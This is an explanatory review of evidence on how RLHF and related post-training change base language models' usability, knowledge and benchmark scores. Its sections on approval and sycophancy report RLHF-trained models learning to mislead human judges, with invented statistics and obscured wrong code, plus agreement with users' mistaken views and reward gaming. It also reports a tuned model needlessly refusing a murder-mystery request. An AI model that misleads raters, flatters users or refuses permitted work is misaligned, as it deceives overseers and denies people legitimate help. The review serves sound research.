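# Does RLHF Make Language Models Better or Worse? The Evidence on Capability, Creativity and Coherence

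## How RLHF changes a base model, and what makes a comparison fair

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. The process starts with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. RLHF is one stage of post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. A base model that has gone through post-training is called a tuned model.

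Researchers and users disagree about what a base model gains or loses from RLHF. Some say that RLHF reduces its creativity and range, a complaint that goes back to 2022 forum posts about "mode collapse", in which a few outputs take nearly all the probability. Others say that the tuned model is more useful, more coherent and at least as intelligent. A third view is that the change is mostly one of style and access, because the model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and post-training teaches it which format to answer in. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, traces this view to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. These positions partly overlap. For example, Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook on RLHF, puts style at the centre of what RLHF does but also holds that it improves capability and usability.

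### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make this product as large as possible for the texts in the training corpus. The corpus often holds 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). To produce new text, a program draws one token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

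The program can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before it draws a token, using a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, these stay the same at T = 1, become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5, and become about 47, 33 and 19 per cent at T = 2. When T is near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token. Measurements of how varied or accurate a model's answers are therefore depend on both the model and the temperature.

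A base model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next, which may not be an answer. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list might. Tülu 3 405B, which was tuned from the same base, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

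The first step from a base model to an RLHF-trained one is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the answer count. SFT datasets have grown much larger. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, used roughly ten thousand examples by Lambert's count. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon fine-tuned an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, on 9.01 million SFT examples.

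The next step produces a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

When a reward model gives two answers the same score, people should prefer each one half the time. If one answer scores a point higher, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95 per cent. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Chang and colleagues used one reward model to score three public collections of comparisons, and the preferred answers averaged 17.06 in one collection and −4.23 in another. They warn against ranking the collections by these numbers.

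The next stage is RLHF in the strict sense. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely. The updated model then generates new answers, and the process repeats.

### The RLHF objective

If nothing held the model back, it would move to whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore maximises a difference of two terms:

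E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y an answer that the model π generates, and π_ref a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference. The first term is the average score of the answers, and it pulls the model towards what the reward model rates highly. The second is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference. The divergence inside it is

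KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

with the average taken over answers from π. In words: look at the answers that the model now gives, ask by what factor each has become more probable than it was under the reference, and average the logarithms. If nothing has changed, the charge is zero.

The divergence penalty is much larger for adopting an answer the reference model rarely gives than for dropping one it often gives. If the reference gives each of two answers half the time and the new model gives only the first, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If the new model instead always gives an answer that the reference would produce once in a million tries, the divergence is log 1,000,000, about 13.8. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward, and the best possible balance between the two has an exact formula, which reweights the reference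 model's probabilities.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give the usual reason for the KL penalty, which is to stop the model from degenerating into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function. The penalty resists increases in the variety of a model's output as well as decreases. Chang and colleagues applied a small KL penalty in a training stage for web search, where a judge of the final result supplied the reward. Without the penalty, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely its probabilities spread, rose from 0.72 to 1.12. With the penalty, it rose only to 0.94.

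The choice of reference model also matters. In the standard recipe, the reference is the SFT model. If SFT has already reduced the base model's range, the KL penalty does not restore that range and somewhat discourages the model from regaining it.

### DPO, RLVR and the place of RLHF in 2026

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and the same kind of human comparisons but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, it minimises

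−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each bracket is the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when this ratio grows for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the ratio acts as the reward. Lambert, who has used DPO on several well-known open models, estimates from experience that it achieves about 80 per cent or more of the final performance at far lower cost. DPO usually learns from a fixed collection of answers, many of which the model would never have written itself, whereas RLHF scores the model's current answers. This difference may matter for everything that follows, and it is why Chang and colleagues chose RLHF.

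In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer by comparing the final number of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running tests on code. The algorithms can be the same as in RLHF, but RLVR uses no human preferences and no learned score that could overrate a pleasing wrong answer. Where the check is good, RLVR trains correctness. It can't be used for a poem or a letter of condolence unless someone writes a program that can grade one.

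Writers often use "RLHF" for all of this. Lambert himself labels a DPO-trained model's answer "post-RLHF". This loose usage can lead readers to misinterpret a study. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares base, SFT and "aligned" checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training) in each of seven model families. The aligned checkpoint comes from DPO in four families, RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics in one. An average over the seven is therefore evidence about post-training, but only weak evidence about RLHF.

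Lambert divides the years since ChatGPT roughly into periods of simple SFT in 2023, DPO in 2024, RLVR and long multi-stage recipes in 2025, and training agents, which act over many turns and use tools, in 2026. He writes that human preferences are still used but are no longer the industry's main focus.

The Amazon recipe has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on instruction following, then three stages of agent training, and finally RLHF. SFT ran on 64 eight-GPU machines for about 13 days and was the largest expense the team could account for. RLHF used eight machines, plus one for the reward model. The reward model was openly available, so the team collected no new human judgements. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easy to game, and a late stage limits how long the model trains against it.

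That short stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts with a language model as judge, from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The other benchmarks that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. These results come from the run the team kept. In earlier trials, an unfiltered set of prompts visibly damaged coding and instruction following, and a different set weakened scientific reasoning. Whether RLHF harmed the model depended on the choice of prompts, which is a reason to be wary of any general verdict on the method.

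Other developers report a similar balance. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, finds that RLVR matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned SFT model in every domain tested. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's gains to larger, more varied and more checkable training tasks, and none to new algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models by SFT and reinforcement learning, then using on-policy distillation in place of the usual mixed reinforcement-learning stage. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to them. These reports don't give a percentage for the whole field, but they make it likely that most of the difference between a 2026 base model and the finished product comes from SFT and from rewards supplied by a program or a task environment,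 with RLHF as a comparatively small last step.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A difference in test scores between a tuned model and a base model is evidence about post-training only if the tuned model started from that exact base checkpoint. Even then, it is evidence about only one post-training recipe. Rufus-Air, the vendor's own GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 were all trained from the same base, but on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, Chang and colleagues measured scores of 76.9, 33.6 and 29.3 per cent respectively. A researcher who tested only one of them would have drawn a very different conclusion depending on which one they picked. Sometimes the checkpoints don't match, though nobody intended this. In *Coopshift*, for example, the published SmolLM2 SFT model is listed as trained from a version of the base that handles longer texts, but the study uses a different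 version as its base model.

The prompt has to suit both models. A tuned model is trained to use a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and a base model has none. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with its tuned version using a different format for each. The base model received plain text to complete, and the tuned model received prompts in its chat template. In an added condition, the wording inside the template matched the base model's prompt, so that a difference in wording would not be mistaken for a difference in training.

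Even with matched wording, it can be unclear what a base model's answer means. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model produces likely text, which can include wrong answers. Some textbooks present a wrong answer and then explain the error, so after "Question: … Answer:" a base model may well continue with option C and then explain why C is incorrect. Chan and colleagues found such demonstrations of faulty reasoning in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They conclude that researchers should not treat a base model's output as an honest attempt at the answer.

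This is a strong argument against concluding that a base model lacks an ability because it fails a task, but it gives less reason to discount a success. A prompt that begins with several correctly solved examples can help, because it makes a correct solution the likely continuation. Laubrock cites work by Lin and colleagues in which a few examples or a suitable prompt got a base model to show much of a tuned model's behaviour. Evaluators should therefore try such a prompt before concluding that a base model lacks an ability.

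Both models also need the same sampling method and the same number of attempts. A single attempt at low temperature doesn't measure the same thing as the best of a hundred at high temperature, which is usually reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Even when these conditions match, a small difference in scores may not reflect a real difference between the models. Chang and colleagues report 90.0 and 88.3 per cent for the same checkpoint in two evaluation runs on the same 30-problem mathematics competition. On a customer-service test in which another language model plays the customer, changing only that other model moved a score by up to 23.7 points.

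The grader can distort a comparison more than any of these factors. Human and automatic judges tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, which is what preference training produces. Lambert prints two answers to the same question from Tülu 3 70B, one after SFT and one after DPO. They contain similar information, but the DPO answer is longer and adds numbered lists and bold headings. Two common automatic evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now correct for length because so many models had risen in the rankings by giving longer answers.

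The bias can be cruder when the grader is a program. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each attempt 100 word problems, and the base model reaches the right number in 70 of them and the tuned model in 60. The grader looks for a last line that begins with "Answer:" and counts everything else as wrong. The tuned model always writes this line. The base model writes it in 40 of its 70 correct solutions, and in the other 30 it leaves the number in the middle of a sentence or runs on into a new problem. The published result is 60 to 40 for the tuned model, although a person reading the solutions would have found 70 to 60 for the base model. Users also want the answer where they can find it, so the test does measure usability, but researchers should not report the result as a loss or gain in mathematical ability.

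Finally, comparing only the base model with the final model shows the combined effect of all the training stages, so it can't show which stage caused a change. In the Amazon recipe, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the SFT checkpoint's score on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, by 5.3 points and lowered its score on a mathematics competition by 2.8 points.

Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He measured how well their answers distinguished the two with d′, a statistic that excludes any general bias towards one answer. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal states. On statements containing a negation, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. For the two models with a public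 checkpoint after each stage, he traced the loss on the authorship task to SFT, which came before any training on preferences. Comparing only the base and final models could have led readers to blame RLHF for that loss.

### Base models that are no longer quite raw

In nearly all the evidence from recent models, the "base" model may already have had some of the training whose effect the comparison is supposed to measure, because developers now often mix instruction data (requests with their answers) into the last part of pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The team, at the Chinese video company Bilibili, trained two versions of a 1.9-billion-parameter base model on 2.8 trillion tokens each, one with instruction data in the final phase and one with all such data filtered out. Neither had any post-training. The version with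 instruction data averaged 64.92 over six standard tests, compared with 50.61 for the other, and scored 28.2 in school mathematics, compared with 12.6.

Part of that gap probably comes from familiarity with the test format. On three of the six tests, Li and colleagues scored each model in two ways, one of which relies on the letter of the answer option, and reported the higher score. The gaps on those three tests are 18 to 23 points, compared with 6 to 10 on the other three. Whatever the mix of skill and format familiarity, a comparison that starts from the first model will show a smaller effect of post-training, good or bad, than one that starts from the second.

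Li and colleagues note that public reports rarely state whether a base model saw such data. One exception is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which lists synthetic pretraining data aimed at factual recall, moral scenarios and multiple-choice questions. For most models, outsiders have little information to check. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of pretraining reports up to August 2026, counts 27 releases that offer open weights but only 14 that give the wider access to development resources needed for a check. Text written by other language models is a related contaminant. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out its presence in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as relatively clean.

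### Which base models are public

The other limit is that the developers of the strongest closed models do not publish the base versions, so outsiders cannot compare these models before and after post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that, among closed models, the effect of post-training cannot be separated statistically from other differences between the models. The study therefore ran its main tests on open models with a checkpoint for every stage of training.

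Some open releases from 2026 do include the base model. NVIDIA published base checkpoints for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with the reward models it used for RLHF. Alibaba released base versions of only some Qwen3.5 sizes, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Fewer model families include checkpoints from the training stages between the base and final models. The table combines these releases with the older families that *Coopshift* and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) list.

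| Model family | Checkpoints listed | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B to 32B), OLMo 3 (7B), OLMo 3.1 (32B) | base, SFT, DPO, final | DPO |
| Tülu 3 (8B), on Llama 3.1 | base, SFT, DPO, final after RLVR | DPO |
| Zephyr (7B), on Mistral | base, SFT, DPO | DPO |
| InternLM2 (7B) | base, SFT, RLHF | RLHF |
| Nemotron-Cascade (8B), on Qwen3 | base, SFT, RLHF | RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | base, final, reward model | RLHF |

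The model families that researchers most often use to compare training stages, OLMo and Tülu, have no RLHF stage in the strict sense. They isolate the effect of DPO instead. The large Nemotron models of 2026 did go through RLHF, but NVIDIA's release lists include no checkpoint from just before that stage. Outsiders can therefore compare SFT and RLHF directly in only two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and both are far smaller than the assistants that most of the dispute is about.

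## Usability: following instructions and pleasing raters

Usability here means how easily a person gets the behaviour they want from a plain request. It is separate from reasoning, the ability to work out an answer step by step, and from knowledge, since a model may hold a fact that only an unusual prompt brings out. For example, a base model asked for the capital of Mongolia may respond with four more quiz questions, although it would complete "The capital of Mongolia is" correctly. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the common failures of this kind: base models repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a form that people dislike.

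A tuned model that avoids these failures is more useful, even if tuning adds no knowledge. It is harder to establish whether post-training adds anything else, and whether raters can tell better answers from more pleasing ones.

### The InstructGPT experiment

The best-known evidence for a gain in usability comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3, then a leading base model, in three sizes of up to 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then ran RLHF on 31,000 prompts. They called the result InstructGPT.

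The judges were about 40 contractors OpenAI had selected with a screening test. The same team had written example answers and ranked outputs for the training. Most of the test prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models in a web interface, none of whom had prompts in the training data. Nearly half of the prompts in the customer data were requests for a piece of writing, such as a short story, and over 96 per cent were in English.

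The judges preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, a prefix of worked examples meant to make it follow instructions, but the judges still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. To choose the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

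These figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model isolates the effect of RLHF. The judges preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73 per cent of the time, so by their assessment RLHF improved the answers beyond what SFT alone had achieved.

To check whether the contractors had trained the model to suit their own taste, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group that had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Customers had written most of the prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have been unfair to GPT-3, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. A remaining limitation is that the judges had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Pairs of judges from the original team agreed with each other 73 per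 cent of the time.

When a task required the model to stick to a given text, such as summarization, the judges could check the answer against that text rather than rely only on taste. On these tasks, they found invented information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's outputs and 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, phrased as instructions, with about a million examples each. The judges preferred InstructGPT to these two models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explain that such collections consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. This helps to explain how InstructGPT could please its users while its scores on some standard benchmarks fell.

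### The argument that tuning only exposes what the base model has

A large gain in usability is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that tuning mainly teaches a model a format for its answers. The argument for it can be set out in four steps:

1. A very small intervention, such as a thousand examples or a well-chosen prompt, turns a base model into a good assistant.
2. So small an intervention cannot contain the knowledge and skills that the assistant then displays.
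3. The base model must therefore have had them already.
4. Larger post-training programmes produce much the same kind of assistant, so they too mainly expose what the base model has.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a thousand examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

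These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so the workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 per cent of cases. The rivals also came from different base models, so the comparison with DaVinci003 is weak evidence about RLHF. Alpaca 65B was a fairer comparison, because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA to it. This suggests that the quality and variety of the examples matter more than their number, though it does not show what a much larger set of equally good examples would have achieved. The test was also favourable to LIMA, because the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the group who wrote these had been in contact with the group who wrote training examples.

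Lin and colleagues went further and left the weights unchanged. They first had Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had gone through SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in its answers, they checked where the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked it first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. The remaining tokens, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", mostly set the style or led into a refusal. In one answer about dogs, the base model would also have written the key word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length.

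This method favors the base model, because at each step the model is given the tuned model's text so far. It would still have chosen a different token at more than one position in five, and a single token can determine the rest of an answer, for example when "I cannot" leads to a refusal or "Here are" leads to a list.

The second experiment is more convincing. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt, URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. The sample answers restate the question in a friendly way, list numbered points and close with a summary, much as ChatGPT does. They put this prompt in front of every request to a base model and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored safety on a separate set of prompts. The averages over all six scores were:

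| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The URIAL prompt closed most of the gap between the weakest model, Llama-2 7B, and its tuned version. The other two models scored slightly higher with the prompt than their tuned versions did. Llama-2 7B's remaining shortfall was almost entirely in safety. Without the safety score, it averaged 4.34 with URIAL and 4.36 when tuned. Tuning also made Llama-2-70B-Chat harder to use in places. It refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently because the request mentioned murder.

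GPT-3 lost in the InstructGPT experiment even with a prompt. Prompting may have worked better here because the newer base models were better and Lin and colleagues designed their examples with more care. But they also modelled the examples on ChatGPT's style and used OpenAI's models as judges, so part of the score may reflect that resemblance. When people chose between pairs of answers, the automatic judgements agreed with 87.8 per cent of their choices. That supports using GPT-4 as a stand-in for human raters, but it is less reassuring if the raters share its bias towards friendly openings and numbered lists.

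### Where prompting falls short of tuning

The second and third steps of the argument are hard to dispute for everyday questions, since three sample exchanges can't teach a model general knowledge. The fourth step is weaker because it extends the argument to larger training programmes. Getting good answers to common requests from a few examples doesn't show that millions of examples and a long run of reinforcement learning add only format. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require tuning, and the open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL.

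Later work supports this limit. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what alignment changes and added only that part to the base model. This made the model safe and less toxic, but it still scored below the fully aligned version on GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

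Part of the trouble is that "exposing what the base model has" can mean almost anything. A base model may need one sentence of prompting to do a task or a month of further training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure this cost by the length of a computer program:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

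Here T is a task, δ is the score to reach on it, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the score. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of fine-tuning examples, or a small set of additional weights, so one scale covers all the usual ways to adapt a model. URIAL is roughly four kilobytes on this scale, and LIMA's training set is roughly three megabytes before compression. The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, short programs suffice for many tasks that are complex without one. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so each program that researchers find gives only an upper limit on C.

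Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They then compared checkpoints of two of the models from before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training. Strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but getting the best performance from the base models typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance.

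This result shows that pretraining put the performance within reach, as Zhou and colleagues had claimed. But the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a one-gigabyte program is a substantial addition to the model, and "exposing" is an odd word for it. The program's length is what matters to a user. A plain request is about as short as a program can be, and a task that needs gigabytes of adaptation is, for practical purposes, a task the model can't do. The measurements don't settle how much post-training taught the models and how much it made existing skills easier to reach, because an undiscovered short program might have worked on the base model as well.

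Critics of the hypothesis, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training. If the ability were already there, they argue, a little fine-tuning should bring out all of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this objection relies on an undefined notion of having an ability, which their measure is meant to replace.

### Whether approval tracks correctness

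Nearly all the evidence so far that RLHF improves usability depends on whether a person or model liked an answer. This is reasonable when the reader is the best judge, as with a letter or a list of ideas, but riskier when a quick reader could miss an error.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known solutions. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model reads a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it writes a program, which is correct only if it passes every hidden check. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for each task and then applied reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models,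 and the other on people's judgements of arguments for QuALITY answers. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest checks, to imitate how their human judges worked.

The 35 judges for QuALITY had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows how the results changed after reinforcement learning. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted, counted only on questions that both versions got wrong.

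| Task and reward | Approval | Judges' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest checks | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The trained models argued for wrong options more consistently and backed them with invented, authoritative-looking statistics. Their wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

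A later examination of the code weakens these numbers as evidence about RLHF in general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the QuALITY reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o estimated lacked the information needed for the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Without that information, the model could learn only to make its answers sound plausible.

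Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern in training, then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward model, correctness rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

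The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and had no human judges. They also found that problem descriptions in the programming task were shortened in about a third of cases, but didn't test whether this explains the result there. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters have no time to check long documents. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, because a person with three minutes cannot read 5,000 tokens carefully either, and commercial raters work under similar pressure. But it does little to justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer, which no developer would do on purpose.

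The experiment therefore shows the effect of preference training when neither the model nor the source of its reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in products, though those systems were trained on feedback from users judging answers to their own questions, not from paid annotators.

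### Longer answers and more agreeable ones

Raters' habits also affect answers without outright errors. Hurried readers often mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Lambert gives this as the basic reason RLHF makes models wordier, since the training fits the average preference of many raters, including those who skim. The scores for URIAL roughly measure the effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had RLHF, averaged 247 words per answer, while Vicuna, an SFT model from the same base, averaged 185. Their overall scores were 4.47 and 4.46, so the judge rated answers that were a third longer almost the same. However, the two models learned from different data, so RLHF may not account for all of the difference in length.

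A model can also learn to write at length before any preference training, by imitating long examples. When Zhou and colleagues assembled the examples for LIMA, they discarded Stack Exchange answers of fewer than 1,200 characters because they wanted the style of a helpful assistant.

Wordiness does the most harm when developers optimise for an automatic judge that scores longer answers higher. Lambert describes a series of papers from 2023 and 2024 whose small models scored extremely well on chat tests but attracted few users. In April 2024, one seven-billion-parameter model outscored versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and he considers it implausible that this reflected general ability. His counterexample is Starling Beta, which was made by giving an existing chat model further preference training. Its answers became longer, but it rose ten places on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers,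 and he concludes that the extra length was useful to them.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken view. A small, ordinary bias in preference data can produce it. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that fits these choices will score the agreeable answer about 0.4 points higher. RLHF then pushes the model towards agreement in every such case, rather than in 60 per cent of them, limited only by the KL penalty and any competing rewards.

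Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, wordy or sycophantic. One of these studies, by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, found increased sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful. In part of that study the model misled people, but this is weaker evidence about normal use because the researchers had told it to deceive them. Developers can correct for length more easily than for sycophancy, because a program can count words and subtract points, but someone has to know the right answer to detect sycophancy.

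### Scores that no rater sees

Defenders of preference training reply that, done well, it also improves results on tests that don't measure human approval. Lambert says that many critics missed this, and that good RLHF raises scores on popular evaluations. But most of the cases he describes, such as Llama 3 and Starling Beta, are successes on Chatbot Arena, which does measure approval. They mainly support the less disputed claim that people like these models.

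The corrected QuALITY run is better evidence. Its reward model had learned from general human preferences, yet the model it trained gained 23 points on questions with known answers. Training on human preferences can therefore make a model more accurate, provided that the reward model has the information needed to judge which answers are correct. However, the starting score of 49 per cent was no better than guessing between two options, and Llama 3.1 may already have been able to read a story but needed training to use that ability in the required format. In that case, much of the improvement was in usability rather than reading skill.

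Other developers have found a trade-off between the two goals. Lambert quotes an early note from Alibaba's Qwen team, which reported that DPO improved human preference scores but lowered benchmark scores. He adds that both DPO and RLHF can severely damage a model's mathematics and coding if developers push them too far to improve chat performance. When the Olmo 3 team chose its final checkpoint, some candidates scored higher with automatic judges of chat, but the team released one with better results in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

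## Knowledge and exam scores before and after tuning

Training a model to be helpful, honest or harmless can lower its performance on other tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the term for the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and allowed for the opposite result, an alignment bonus. Most of the evidence comes from exams and benchmarks with known answers, so it depends less on raters' tastes than the evidence on usability does. A lower score is still easy to misread, because a model can fail a question even when it has learned the answer.

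### Three causes of a lower score

A tuned model may score lower than its base model because it has lost knowledge, which then has to be taught again. It may also have the knowledge but not express it, in which case a better prompt may be enough. Or it may give a correct answer that the grader rejects, in which case the grader needs to be improved.

Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. They can first have a person regrade the same answers. If the score recovers, the original grading was wrong. They can then keep the weights fixed and change the prompt, for example by adding worked examples or asking for related facts first. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the knowledge. They can also train the model briefly on other facts and see whether the missing ones return. The training data must not contain the missing facts, or the model may relearn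 them.

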